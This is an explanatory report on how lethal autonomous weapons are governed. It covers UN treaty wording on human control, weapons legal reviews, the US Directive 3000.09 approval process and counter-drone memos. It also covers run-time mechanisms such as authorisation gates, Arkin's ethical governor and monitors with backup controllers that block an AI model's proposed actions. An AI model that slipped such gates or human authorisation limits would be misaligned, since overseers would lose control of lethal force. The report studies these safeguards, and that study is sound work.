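Neither condition requires a person to approve or watch every shot. An autonomous battery with well-chosen limits and a well-informed commander could satisfy both, while a semi-autonomous one could fail if its operator approved whatever the system recommended. This is an advantage over counting the people in the loop. The weakness is that both conditions are matters of degree, so a treaty has to specify how closely a weapon must follow human reasons, and whose reasons count when a commander and a lawyer disagree.

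### The rival wordings

Governments have mostly preferred other phrases to "human control". Since 2012 US policy has required weapons to allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use ...". This wording refers to judgement rather than control, and "appropriate" gives the Pentagon room to set different levels for different weapons and missions.

The UK's 2022 policy on AI in defence called for "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. Under the policy, this could mean real-time supervision or setting operating parameters beforehand. Taken alone, "involvement" is the weakest of the terms, since a person can be involved in a decision without controlling it.

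The CCW GGE on LAWS's *Rolling Text* (2025), a draft by the UN expert group, used the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control". On this wording, a person must form a judgement and also be able to make the weapon conform to it. A commander who sets sensible limits for a weapon battery at dusk could satisfy the US, British and UN phrases as long as nothing changes. If villagers then move onto a nearby road, the commander's earlier judgement or involvement may be enough for the US and British phrases, but "control" suggests that somebody can still intervene.

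Delegates also disagreed about whether the clause described existing law or added to it. The chair, Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands, moved it from the part of the draft on existing humanitarian law to the part on obligations specific to autonomous weapons, as Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report* recorded. The ICRC maintains that control over effects follows from existing rules. Israel told the group that human control is only one possible means of complying with the rules, not a rule in its own right.

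At the final session, the chair proposed reversing the order to "control and human judgment". Israel welcomed the change because the old order could suggest continuing human control over a weapon in operation. Pakistan objected because, with "human" applied only to "judgment", a reader might conclude that a machine could exercise control. Norway called the reversal a major concession but would accept it if the surrounding paragraphs kept the substance of human control.

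The delegates disagreed most over what a person must still be able to do after a weapon is activated. The chair's proposal allowed direct or indirect control, provided that people determined from an attack's anticipated effects that it would comply with the law. Pakistan warned that this determination could replace control. A commander might make it carefully and in good faith, yet have no means of restraining the weapon afterwards. Ireland proposed that people must also remain able to act on their judgement throughout the operation. Singapore replied that this would be impossible in air defence, where threats can arrive within seconds.

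Norway suggested a position between them. Under its proposal, people must be able to apply a judgement to the weapon whenever the law requires one, but they need not control the weapon constantly. Norway also wanted to limit the number of engagements before someone must renew the authorisation. This approach would suit the illustrative battery. An operator with two minutes can stop a shot at a single drone, and a limit of, say, ten launches would require a person to decide again during a long raid. If the data link failed, the battery would have to stop or work within limits so narrow that it would probably need no new judgement.

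### The expert group's final text

The group belongs to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose protocols cover mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers, among others. It adopted its final report by consensus early on 5 September 2026. The report is not binding and uses the reversed phrase, "control and human judgment". The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* records a later meeting at which In den Bosch said the agreed elements specify how people exercise control and judgement. They also require that people can understand a weapon's use and anticipated effects in different circumstances.

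The report describes a lethal autonomous weapon system by what it can do. In a statement that the United Nations transcribed shortly before the adoption, the chair, In den Bosch, explained that a system's purpose or primary function does not matter. A weapon that can select its own targets therefore seems to fit the description even if standing orders tell its crew to choose each target, whereas its category under the Pentagon's definitions can change with the orders. For groups of targets, In den Bosch distinguished between a particular formation and a class of objects, much as the Pentagon does.

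Much of the detail disappeared in the last days. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that Russia and the United States, among others, insisted on changes to widely supported provisions. The final version does not mention design and development, ethical considerations, predictability, reliability, explainability or traceability. These omissions affect both of the philosophers' conditions. Designers determine which reasons a weapon can respond to, and without traceable records it is hard to connect an outcome to a person who understood the system. The requirement that people can understand a weapon's effects only partly makes up for these omissions.

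France listed further omissions, including legal reviews of modified weapons and limits on a system's ability to change its own mission parameters. The second omission is especially serious for a design that relies on delegation limits, because limits that the software can rewrite are not a human decision. Türkiye joined the consensus on the understanding that the text created no new legal obligations and did not represent settled customary law.

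### The November 2026 Review Conference

The parties to the convention met in Geneva from 16 November 2026 to decide what to do with the report. Amnesty International, Stop Killer Robots and Human Rights Watch (2026) wanted a one-year mandate to negotiate a binding protocol. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed negotiations on binding rules, but the effort failed (Los Angeles Times, *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots*, 2026). The convention has 128 parties and works by consensus, so a single state can block a proposal.

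Some delegations objected even to the word "negotiate". The conference president, Julien Thöni of Switzerland, said the parties had settled on "develop" instead, according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. The expert group received a new mandate for 2027 and 2028. Anews, a Turkish outlet, reports that the group will develop an instrument on how humanitarian law applies to autonomous weapons. In 2028 the group will recommend the instrument's legal form, which could be a binding protocol.

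Around 100 states supported binding rules within a fairly short time, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposed approach, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. Anews reported that the ICRC regretted the missed opportunity and pointed to a UN General Assembly committee resolution in which 163 states had called for negotiations on an instrument.

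The three opponents differ somewhat. Russia said in September that it saw no convincing argument for new restrictions and that states should decide for themselves what form human control takes. Israel considers existing humanitarian law sufficient. The United States prefers national guidelines to binding international rules, according to The Straits Times' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva*. But the United States also asked for a multi-year mandate, with expert subgroups and voluntary exchanges about state practice.

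Opposition to an immediate treaty went beyond these three. The news outlet RBC-Ukraine, relaying The Guardian's account, reported that the UK, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Türkiye also favoured a non-binding agreement. In September, however, France had told the other parties that it could accept a mandate to negotiate. Diplomats told The Guardian that Russia had deliberately drawn out the talks, while the US delegation had sought a statement that everyone could accept.

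The convention is therefore unlikely to produce a binding treaty on autonomous weapons before 2028. Until it does, the commander of the illustrative battery must follow Article 57 or its customary equivalent, and any stricter rules the commander's own government adopts.

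## Legal reviews and approvals before a system is fielded

Under Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare must determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Each state chooses who carries out this weapons review and what evidence they need, and it does not have to publish the review. The United States is not a party to the protocol, but Pentagon policy still requires legal reviews of weapons.

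### A weapons review, step by step

A review of the illustrative counter-drone battery would begin with a description of the weapon and its intended use. Reviewers need to know the interceptor's range and warhead, who sets the delegation limits, what the software does when it loses its data link, and where wreckage is likely to land. A description of the launcher alone would be inadequate because it would leave out how targets are chosen.

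The reviewers next need test evidence, and more of it than people tend to expect. Suppose they want 95% confidence that the software mistakes fewer than one light aircraft in 500 for a drone. If the true rate were exactly one in 500, the chance of n test runs without a mistake would be 0.998ⁿ, which drops below 5% only when n reaches about 1,500. So the battery needs about 1,500 runs without a mistake, or nearly 2,400 if there is one mistake. The runs also have to resemble the conditions at the base. Flying the same aircraft past the radar 1,500 times on clear days would show very little about how the software classifies a glider in fog.

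The lawyers then check whether any treaty bans or restricts the particular weapon. The protocol on blinding lasers, for example, could matter if the battery used a laser instead of interceptors. They also consider whether the weapon would cause unnecessary suffering or widespread, long-term and severe damage to the environment. Finally, they consider whether its users can direct it at a specific military objective and limit its effects. Most of the difficulty with an autonomous weapon lies in this last question, because the answer depends on the software's error rates and on the limits people set for it.

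A review normally judges a weapon in its expected use and cannot clear each future attack. Reviewers can narrow the expected use by attaching conditions. For the battery, they might allow firing only at small drones, only while the crew has a live feed from air traffic control, and only with the software version that the testers used. An authorised official then signs the review, and the conditions should go to the unit with the weapon. A base commander who never receives them may set delegation limits that the lawyers had ruled out.

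### Learning systems and software updates

A legal review covers the weapon the lawyers examined, which may differ from the one the crew later uses. A shell stays the same for decades, but engineers may retrain a drone classifier every month because the enemy keeps changing its drones. Without any further review, the crew would be using a weapon that nobody had reviewed, but repeating the whole review after each retraining would leave the battery with an out-of-date classifier for much of the year.

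In the US, Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, the policy on autonomy in weapon systems, covers changes made after a weapon's initial operational tests. Any such change must be tested enough to show that it has not degraded critical safety features. If an update alters how the weapon moves between operating modes, such as from tracking to firing, the Pentagon's test director may require a new operational test of the whole system. The military services must also watch for changes in the weapon's surroundings that call for more testing, even if the software stays the same. The news outlet NOTUS reported in *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* that the directive does not cover specific testing protocols for AI. The directive does contain general testing requirements for AI.

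A modified autonomous weapon needs fresh approval from senior officials only if changes to its algorithms, missions, operating environments, targets or expected enemy countermeasures take it substantially outside what they approved before. The directive does not define "substantially", and retraining is hard to judge because training the illustrative battery's classifier on new images may change which objects the battery fires at without changing the program's code. Measured behaviour would be a better guide than the code. The original approval could, for example, set a maximum error rate for light aircraft and a closed list of target types, and an update that broke either limit would need a new legal review.

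Small changes can also add up. Suppose each of ten updates raises the battery's rate of misidentifying light aircraft by 15%. Engineers who compare each version with the previous one might reasonably call every change minor, but after ten updates the error rate would be about four times as high, rising from, say, one in 500 to roughly one in 125. Comparing each version with the one the officials approved would show the total increase.

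Software that keeps learning in the field is even harder to review, because it may differ from the reviewed version after a single night. The simplest remedy is to let the battery collect data during operations but not change its software until engineers have tested the update and released it as a new version. This slows adaptation, which partly conflicts with the directive's requirement that testers confirm engineers can rapidly reprogram a weapon's autonomy algorithms. Rapid reprogramming is meant to correct bad behaviour quickly, but it also lets engineers change a weapon faster than anyone can review it.

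### Whether decision-support systems need review

It is unclear whether weapons reviews apply to decision-support systems at all. Directive 3000.09 excludes systems that are not weapon systems. The company Scale AI uses the term "agentic warfare" for software that plans, tests and carries out multi-step actions on a commander's behalf. According to Just Security, such software has no clear place in the Pentagon's categories.

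The case for reviewing such software is that Article 36 covers methods of warfare as well as weapons, and a force that picks targets from a machine-ranked list is arguably using a new method. Recent experience also suggests that serious errors can arise outside the weapon itself. NOTUS reports that US forces mistakenly struck a girls' school in Iran that they had labelled as a military facility, reportedly because of outdated data. Public accounts do not establish that AI caused the mistake. A legal review of the missile could not have found the error, whatever its cause, but a review of the targeting process might have.

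The main objection to treating every tool that informs an attack as a method of warfare is that almost everything informs an attack, so lawyers would have to review even maps and weather forecasts. Commanders must also verify targets whatever software they use, so the law already applies when they decide to attack. The objection is sound against a rule that covers every tool, but weak against a narrower one. The House defence bill's test of whether AI would "materially influence" a decision on force would exclude weather forecasts but include a camera whose software labels tracks as hostile, even though the camera cannot fire.

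### Directive 3000.09 as a decision tree

Under the directive, US weapons with some autonomy may need a policy approval in addition to the legal review. The table follows the 2023 text, with the questions ordered so they are easy to apply.

| Question | If yes | If no |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Is it a weapon system that the directive covers? Cyber tools, mines, unarmed platforms, and unguided or manually guided munitions fall outside. | Go to 2 | The directive does not apply |
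| 2. Does it have any mode meant to select and engage targets without an operator? | Go to 3 | No senior review |
| 3. Does it use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against equipment? | No senior review | Go to 4 |
| 4. Can an operator supervise and stop it, does it attack only equipment, and is it for one of the defensive uses listed below? | No senior review | Go to 5 |
| 5. Does an earlier senior approval still cover it? | No new review | Go to 6 |
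| 6. Has the deputy secretary of defense granted a waiver for urgent military need? | It may go ahead without senior review | Senior review before formal development and again before fielding |

The defensive uses in question 4 are local defence of an occupied base, or of a vehicle or ship with people aboard, against time-critical or saturation attacks (attacks too numerous to handle one by one). Defence of deployed uncrewed vehicles and vessels also counts.

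A weapon that reaches senior review needs approval from three officials before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve it both times. The third official is the under secretary for research and engineering before development and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment before fielding.

In the earlier review, the officials check that the design leaves room for appropriate human judgement and accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets. The weapon must also keep each engagement within the time and area its commander intends. If it can't, it must stop or get further input from an operator. The general counsel's office helps with a preliminary legal review. By the second review, tests must have shown how the weapon performs against a realistic enemy, operators must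 have adequate training, and the lawyers must have finished their review.

Any of the officials involved may request the waiver. It removes the senior review but not the directive's separate requirements for testing and for legal review of new or modified weapons. The directive sets no expiry date for waivers. AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, summarises a legislative provision that would require the Pentagon to notify Congress within 30 days of granting a waiver, giving the reasons and expected duration.

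Nothing in the tree amounts to a ban. When the Pentagon released the current version of the directive in 2023, Michael Horowitz, who led the office responsible for it, told Breaking Defense that it did not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system. A defence official more recently told NOTUS that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop when using autonomous capabilities". That claim is hard to reconcile with the directive, which sets out how to get autonomous weapons approved.

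People outside the government also cannot tell whether the senior review is a demanding test or a formality, because they have no figures on approvals, refusals and waivers. A Pentagon spokesperson refused to discuss the review of any particular weapon, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023).

### Why many base defences are exempt

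The illustrative battery is exempt at question 4 of the decision tree because an operator can stop it, it attacks drones rather than people, and it protects an occupied base against raids that leave two minutes to respond. The directive gives no reason for this exemption, but several are easy to infer. Forces had used automatic defences against missiles for decades before the directive first appeared in 2012. The defended area is small and well known, and if the system fails to fire, the people it protects may die.

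An exempt weapon meant only for missiles or drones can still hit a crewed aircraft if it misidentifies its target. In 2003, US Patriot air-defence batteries shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18 over Iraq, killing three airmen. The exemption therefore makes most sense as a judgement that ordinary testing and legal review are enough for these weapons, and the directive still requires both. Before development and again before fielding, officials must also document why a weapon qualifies for the exemption.

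A local order can take a weapon outside the exemption. Suppose the illustrative base commander authorises the battery to keep firing while the operator's link is down. The directive defines an operator-supervised weapon as one designed to let operators stop engagements before unacceptable damage occurs, even if the system fails. A battery that keeps firing when nobody can stop it no longer fits that definition. The directive also forbids combatant commanders, who run US operations in a region or field, to use a system outside its exemption without specific approval. The base commander's order may therefore need three signatures from Washington, even if it seems like a practical response to jamming. The same would be true of guns on the base's fence that fire at people, because the exemption covers only equipment as targets.

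### The update ordered in June 2026

National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, or NSPM-11, ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year after that. President Trump signed the memorandum on 5 June (Liang, 2026, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*), so the deadline fell on 3 September. No public text of an update had surfaced by early December. The Pentagon may have missed the deadline, or it may have issued an update without releasing it, as it did with its targeting doctrine in April. A 2023 law requires it to notify the congressional defence committees within 30 days of changing the directive, so some lawmakers may know more than the public. Until a new text appears, the 2023 version remains the best public guide.

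The White House memorandum, which gives some idea of the update's direction, calls for faster adoption, fewer "unnecessary barriers", and AI that is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. It defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and take corrective action as needed. This is looser than the directive's definition of operator supervision, because an operator can take corrective action after the damage is done. If the update replaced the directive's wording with the memorandum's, the illustrative battery might count as controllable even if its operator could only switch it off after a bad shot.

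Ruben Gallego, a Democratic senator from Arizona, objected to the timetable in a letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth. Gallego (2026) questioned whether 90 days allowed enough analysis of the risks to US troops and asked how the new text would prevent friendly fire. He also warned that allies may restrict access to bases or airspace after an accident, which gives an adversary a reason to trick a hastily fielded weapon into causing one. Horowitz, who has since left the Pentagon, told NOTUS that the update was less of a worry because the military has its own reasons to want reliable weapons. Soldiers' interest in avoiding weapons that might fire on them gives less protection to civilians, who have no say in what the military buys.

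Congress may put parts of the directive into law. The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft of the 2027 defence bill would make the existing review process a legal requirement, according to Liang. It would also require weapons to record how they select targets, and would create a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. The House version leaves more to the Pentagon. Negotiators were still working on a final text when Defense Daily's *HASC Chair Rogers Casts Doubt On ‘Right To Repair’ Reform* appeared.

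### The counter-drone memorandum

For counter-drone systems, the Pentagon has shifted the burden of justification from the commanders who request them to the officials who review the requests. Previously, a commander had to persuade each office in turn, and an office that did nothing had in effect refused. A memo from Hegseth, dated 28 September 2026 and made public on 2 October, now requires reviewing officials to treat delay as an operational risk (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits*).

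*Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*, a Pentagon announcement reprinted in The St Kitts Nevis Observer, sets out the new procedure. ("Department of War" is the administration's name for the Department of Defense.) An official who refuses a request must document the reasons and send them to Joint Interagency Task Force 401, the Pentagon body that coordinates counter-drone work. If an office has not acted within 30 days, the request does not count as approved, and the requester notifies the secretary's office. Legal reviews of counter-drone weapons should generally take no more than 10 days.

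The 10 days begin only when the lawyers have the information they need. For the illustrative battery, the 1,500 test runs would come before then, so the limit shortens the legal analysis and not the testing. Reviewers can still delay the review somewhat by declaring the file incomplete, but whether they do may depend on how the secretary's office treats those who use this power.

To keep offices from repeating one another's work, the memo also bars a service from redoing a safety review for the same system, configuration and use unless a material change creates a new risk. ExecutiveGov adds that officials must use existing approvals from other services and agencies to speed up their own, and will grant interim or time-limited approvals when tests point to low or manageable risk. Reusing an approval makes sense if the two cases are alike, but an approval for a battery in an empty desert would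 be a poor basis for fielding the same battery beside a village, even against the same threat. Systems that are not weapons, such as passive sensors, are exempt from extensive review. That seems reasonable for a plain microphone, but less so for a sensor whose software identifies hostile targets for the launcher.

These rules require a signed explanation for a refusal, but the published summaries include no matching requirement for an approval. An official who is unsure will therefore find it easier to approve. Requiring a short written reason for either decision would still discourage needless delay, and it would leave a record of why someone judged the weapon safe enough.

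Hegseth issued a "corrected copy" of the counter-drone guidance, dated 5 November. *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) reports that it removes references to a deputy general counsel who was to provide legal support for the Pentagon's drone programmes and help coordinate a fielding review. Completed legal reviews now reach the general counsel's office through the task force's own legal adviser. This gives a larger role to a lawyer inside an organisation whose job is to get counter-drone systems into use quickly, although the general counsel still receives the reviews. None of the reported changes affects the 10-day or 30-day limits.

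The memo does not change the rules on using the systems, where some of the worst confusion has been. US law allows the Pentagon to act against drones that threaten certain "covered" sites in the United States. The DoD Inspector General (2026) found that, as of May 2025, the Pentagon's policy office and the military services kept separate, conflicting lists of these sites. If the illustrative airbase were in the United States and appeared on only one list, its commander could have a fully approved battery and still not know whether switching it on was lawful. Guidance from December 2025 replaced about ten older memos and gave commanders more discretion, according to the Department of War's *C-UAS Policy in the U.S. Homeland*.

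Project Agincourt is a one-year effort to bring the US military's scattered drone programmes under a new Autonomous Warfare Command, which is due to reach initial capability by 1 October 2027. The project's leaders intend to consult Congress on giving the command acquisition powers like those of a military service. If Congress does not act, the secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary", according to a memo quoted in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026). Under the current directive, the services test their own weapons and submit them for senior review. A command that both bought and promoted autonomous weapons would need someone outside it to check them.

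### Australia and the United Kingdom

Australia relies less on approval by a few senior officials and more on having a named person accountable at every stage. The Australian Department of Defence's *Policy Settings for Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Defence* (2025) requires each AI capability to have an identifiable official, the Accountable Officer, who answers for it at its current stage of the life cycle. The role passes to someone else when, for example, the capability moves from acquisition into service, and both the transfer and any delegation of authority must be recorded. The officer remains accountable for delegated tasks.

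Before handing over, the outgoing Accountable Officer must document and accept the system's risks, limitations and controls, and explain them to the successor. This requirement partly deals with the tracing problem at the illustrative battery, where the base commander did not know the error rate. With a documented handover, the service that runs the base would at least learn the error rate. The commander might still not learn it, because the policy's examples of Accountable Officers are capability managers, sponsors and design authorities, who may work far from any airfield.

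The Australian Department of Defence requires controls on all its AI to be proportionate to the likely and potential consequences, so a tool that schedules lorry repairs should face lighter checks than one that picks targets. The requirement covers decision support, which closes a gap in the US directive. For AI in a weapon system, staff must seek legal advice at the earliest opportunity on whether and when an Article 36 review is necessary, and the need can recur throughout the system's life. The weakness is that "proportionate" leaves much to the officer's judgement. The US directive is narrower, but it makes clear to a programme manager which three people must sign.

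The UK, which like Australia is a party to the protocol, carries out its own Article 36 reviews. In November 2024, its Ministry of Defence added JSP 936, a directive on dependable AI. JSP 936 also requires closer scrutiny of riskier systems, but it relies on senior officers for responsible AI within the ministry's main organisations. These officers can hold many projects to one standard, while an Australian Accountable Officer should know a single system better. The two arrangements could be combined, with a named owner for each weapon and a senior officer who checks the owners.

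### Whether approvals save lives or cost them

Both sides of the argument over the speed of approvals want to prevent deaths. Requiring approval can stop a faulty weapon from reaching a unit, but the delay can leave the unit without a weapon that would have protected it. Directive 3000.09 also recognises the second danger. It defines minimising failure as reducing unintended engagements to acceptable levels while still meeting the mission, and rules out treating a weapon that never fires as the safest.

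A rough calculation with invented numbers shows how the delay worth accepting for a review depends on the risk of attack. Suppose the illustrative airbase has a 2% chance of a drone raid each month, an unopposed raid would kill ten people, and the battery would save eight of them. Each month of delay leads to an average of 0.02 × 8 = 0.16 additional deaths. Suppose also that a full review has a 5% chance of catching a fault that would otherwise kill four people, such as those aboard a light aircraft. The review saves an average of 0.05 × 4 = 0.2 lives, so it is worth a delay of up to 0.2 ÷ 0.16 = 1.25 months, or a little over five weeks. In a war zone with a 50% chance of a raid each month, delay leads to an average of four additional deaths a month, and the same review is worth a delay of only about a day and a half.

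A single ten-day deadline for legal review may be too hurried at a quiet base and too slow at one under attack. The memo's interim approvals suit the base under attack better, because the crew could use the battery at once within narrow limits while testing continued. They make less sense as a routine shortcut in the United States, where the recent drone incursions that Vincent describes have raised fears of foreign surveillance. An interim approval also needs a firm end date, or a busy unit will keep relying on it long after people have forgotten which tests were missing.

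How many people die because reviews delay defences, and how many lives reviews save, is mostly unknown. In January 2024, a drone killed three American soldiers at Tower 22, a base in Jordan. The attack shows that weak defences can be deadly, but not that a legal or safety review had delayed better ones. KJZZ reported that six of the ten officials whom the Government Accountability Office surveyed said their teams had identified risks in using their AI projects in operations. Reviews are meant to find such risks, but the survey does not show how many of them would have killed anyone.

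There is better evidence that the Pentagon has too few people to do the checking. Its Responsible AI division had permission to hire ten people in 2023 but had filled only three of the posts by February 2026, according to KJZZ. The administration's budget request would also cut the office of the Pentagon's test director by two-thirds, Liang reports, although the Senate bill would give that office more to do. This shortage, rather than the number of reviews, may cause part of the delay that commanders complain about. If so, hiring more reviewers would shorten the wait without weakening the checks, whereas a deadline alone would make each reviewer look less closely. The incident repository in the Senate bill would record faults that reviews had missed, which would help to show how much close review matters.

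## How limits on authority are enforced while a system operates

A legal review can require a weapon to fire only at small drones, but the requirement doesn't prevent other shots unless part of the weapon enforces it. Engineers can train the AI model to follow the limit, which makes a forbidden shot unlikely but still possible. An authorisation gate between the model and the launcher enforces the limit regardless of the model's output.

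### The authorisation gate as a rule

In the illustrative battery, the AI model can propose a launch but cannot trigger one. Each proposal goes to the gate, which permits the launch only if it meets all six conditions below. The limits in these conditions are invented.

| Condition | Tonight's limit | What the gate uses to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Target type | Small drones only | The software's classification |
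| Place | Interception inside the 8 km ring and away from the village | Radar track and a map of hold-fire sectors |
| Time | Interception before 06:00 | Clock |
| Identification confidence | At least 95% | The classifier's score, checked against test results |
| Expected harm | At most a 1% chance per shot of injuring someone on the ground | Wreckage model and population map |
| Human authorisation | An order from the base commander, still in force, with some of its ten launches left | Digital signature, headquarters' list of who may sign, and a launch count |

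A launch must meet every condition, so a strong result on one cannot make up for a weak result on another. The gate blocks firing over the village however high the probability that the target is hostile. A model that combined all the conditions into a single score might allow it if that probability were high enough.

Missing information has to count as a failed condition. If the population map does not load, the gate cannot confirm that the expected harm is within the limit, so the battery holds fire. *Silent Failures in Physical AI* (2026), by Barak Or, head of the company STATE16, reviews research on controlling AI that moves physical machines. It argues that a model's confidence in an action does not guarantee that the action is safe. In the paper's scheme, a gate can authorise an action, modify it, block it, switch to a fallback or escalate to a person. The paper calls it a "silent failure"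 when the gate authorises an invalid action while everything appears to be working.

Stale or imprecise data call for a wider safety margin. Let c(a, s) measure how far action a would break a limit if the true situation were s, with zero or less meaning that it stays within the limit. A cautious gate permits the action only if

max c(a, s) ≤ 0,

where the maximum covers every limit and every situation s that the sensors cannot rule out. Suppose wreckage can fall 300 m from an interception and the radar locates a drone to within 100 m. The interception must then be at least 400 m from the village sector. If the radar loses the drone for four seconds, the drone could have moved another 200 m in any direction, and the margin grows to 600 m. A shot that the gate would have permitted a moment earlier now fails, even if the model is as confident as before.

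### One raid through the gate

Suppose the battery's interceptors fly at 200 metres per second and the drones, as before, at 50. At 02:00 the radar detects a drone 8 km out. A minute later it is 5 km away, and the software, now 97% confident, proposes a launch. The interceptor would meet the drone 20 seconds later, 4 km from the base. The gate checks that meeting point rather than the drone's current position, because the wreckage will fall there. The point is over empty fields and the launch meets the other conditions, so the gate permits it, though the operator can still veto it.

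The interceptor misses. The base commander's order requires the operator to approve every repeat shot, so the gate blocks a second launch until the operator approves it. To be useful, that launch must happen by the time the drone is 2.5 km away, which leaves 30 seconds to establish that the first shot missed and decide whether to fire again.

At 03:00 the radio link between the operator and the launcher fails. The operator's console sends a short signal every second, and the gate treats the link as lost after three missing signals, in which time a drone covers 150 m. The commander has ordered the battery to hold fire if the link is lost, so it does, while the equipment tries a backup cable and an alarm alerts the crew. The commander could instead have written a narrower permission for this case, perhaps two launches over the northern fields within ten minutes. That permission would have to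 expire quickly, because the commander could not withdraw it while the launcher was out of contact. For a battery defending a US base, such a permission could also end its exemption from senior review.

The radar picks up another drone at 05:58:50, after the crew has restored the link. At 05:59:50 the software proposes a launch that would hit at 06:00:10, ten seconds after the order expires. The gate holds the launch and sends the base commander a request to renew the order. The last useful launch is at 06:00:40, so the commander has 50 seconds to answer. The designers applied the time limit to impact rather than launch because the flying club beside the base may send up its first aircraft at six.

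In all these cases the gate works as designed. But it would also permit a shot above villagers gathered on a road that the population map shows as empty, because it enforces the limits and data people give it, including any that are out of date.

### Arkin's ethical governor

Roboticists proposed a separate component with a veto over weapons well before current AI. *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (2018) notes that researchers generally credit Ronald Arkin and colleagues at Georgia Tech with the first implementation of ethical reasoning in a machine. Arkin's group described this "ethical governor" for autonomous weapons in 2009 and named it after the device that kept steam engines within safe speeds.

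The governor intercepted any lethal action that the robot's control system proposed. It turned sensor data into logical statements, such as that the target was near a cultural landmark, and tested them against prohibitions and obligations. The prohibitions came from the law of war and the rules of engagement. The obligations came only from the rules of engagement, for example that the robot must engage enemy convoys. The governor allowed an attack only if it broke no prohibition and at least one obligation required it, so it blocked attacks that were lawful but not required.

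If an attack passed both tests, the governor searched the available weapons and release points for the combination that would destroy the target with the least harm to others. It then compared the remaining harm with a table that matched five levels of military necessity to four levels of collateral damage. The table allowed no collateral damage when necessity was lowest and high collateral damage when it was highest.

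Arkin's team tested the governor on a simulated drone. In one scenario, enemy soldiers had gathered for a funeral in a cemetery, and the governor blocked the attack because the site counted as a cultural landmark. In another, a convoy stood between a hospital, a block of flats and a taxi. The governor found a release point for a 500-pound bomb that spared both buildings but might kill the people in the taxi. Whether those deaths were acceptable depended on the values in the table, which the researchers had made up for the demonstration. The software applied a judgement about proportionality that a person had already expressed in numbers.

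The design also allowed for human override. Each rule had a setting that showed whether it was active, which the designers could use for operator overrides. Changes to the rules that encoded the law of war needed two people's permission. Arkin told the science writer Paul Hyman that a message would go to military lawyers for review after the event, which Arkin hoped would discourage soldiers from illegal attacks. Arkin did not know whether the Pentagon meant to use the design.

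Its main weakness was its dependence on perception. *Criticizing Ethics According to Artificial Intelligence* (2024) objects that the robot must classify a situation correctly before any coded rule can apply to it. Arkin's team assumed that machines would eventually be able to tell targets apart in combat. The objection also applies to the battery's gate wherever the gate relies on the classifier. If the software labelled a light aircraft a drone with 97% confidence, the aircraft would pass the checks on target type and confidence, and only the other four conditions could stop the shot.

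Later researchers kept the separate component that can block an action. In 2017 Arkin and a colleague reused it to monitor interactions between patients with Parkinson's disease and their caregivers, replacing the original reasoning with a simpler set of rules. Others tried to prove mathematically that software always follows its ethical rules, although *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* (2015) found little direct work of this kind on practical autonomous systems.

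### Run-time assurance

Blocking a command is enough for a stationary launcher, but a machine already in motion also needs a safe alternative command. Run-time assurance provides this by pairing a complex main controller, which may be an AI model or a person, with a monitor and a simple backup controller that engineers have thoroughly verified. The monitor lets the main controller's commands through unless one would take the machine outside a safe set of conditions, in which case the backup takes over.

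Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, distinguish this safe set from the larger set of conditions that break no rule yet. Consider a car approaching a wall at speed v, at distance d, with maximum braking a. It breaks no rule until it hits the wall, but it is safe only if it can still stop, which requires

v² ≤ 2ad.

A car travelling at 20 metres per second and braking at 5 metres per second squared needs 40 metres to stop. If it is 30 metres from an obstacle, it has not hit anything yet, but no controller can prevent the collision. The backup controller therefore has to act at the edge of the safe set, while there is still room to brake.

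An interceptor in flight has the same problem. Suppose it needs two seconds to break off and destroy itself, during which it travels 400 m, and its wreckage can carry another 400 m. It must begin to break off at least 800 m before the edge of the village sector. A gate that checked only whether the interceptor was over the village would act too late.

The best-known fielded example is the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, which the US Air Force began installing on F-16 fighters in 2014. It compares the aircraft's predicted recovery path with a terrain map. If the path would come within a safety buffer above the ground, the system rolls the wings level and pulls up. In May 2016 a student pilot passed out while turning at nearly nine times the force of gravity, and the aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The instructor was shouting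 over the radio for the student to recover when Auto GCAS pulled the aircraft out of the dive, less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

Its designers' requirements were, in order of priority, to do no harm, not to interfere, and to prevent collisions. Preventing collisions came last because pilots would switch off a system that interrupted them, and one said that a single false pull-up would probably be enough. In a 1995 study, pilots dived towards the ground and pulled up when they felt they had to. The designers concluded from the results that pilots would not regard an automatic recovery as a nuisance if it started less than 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment.

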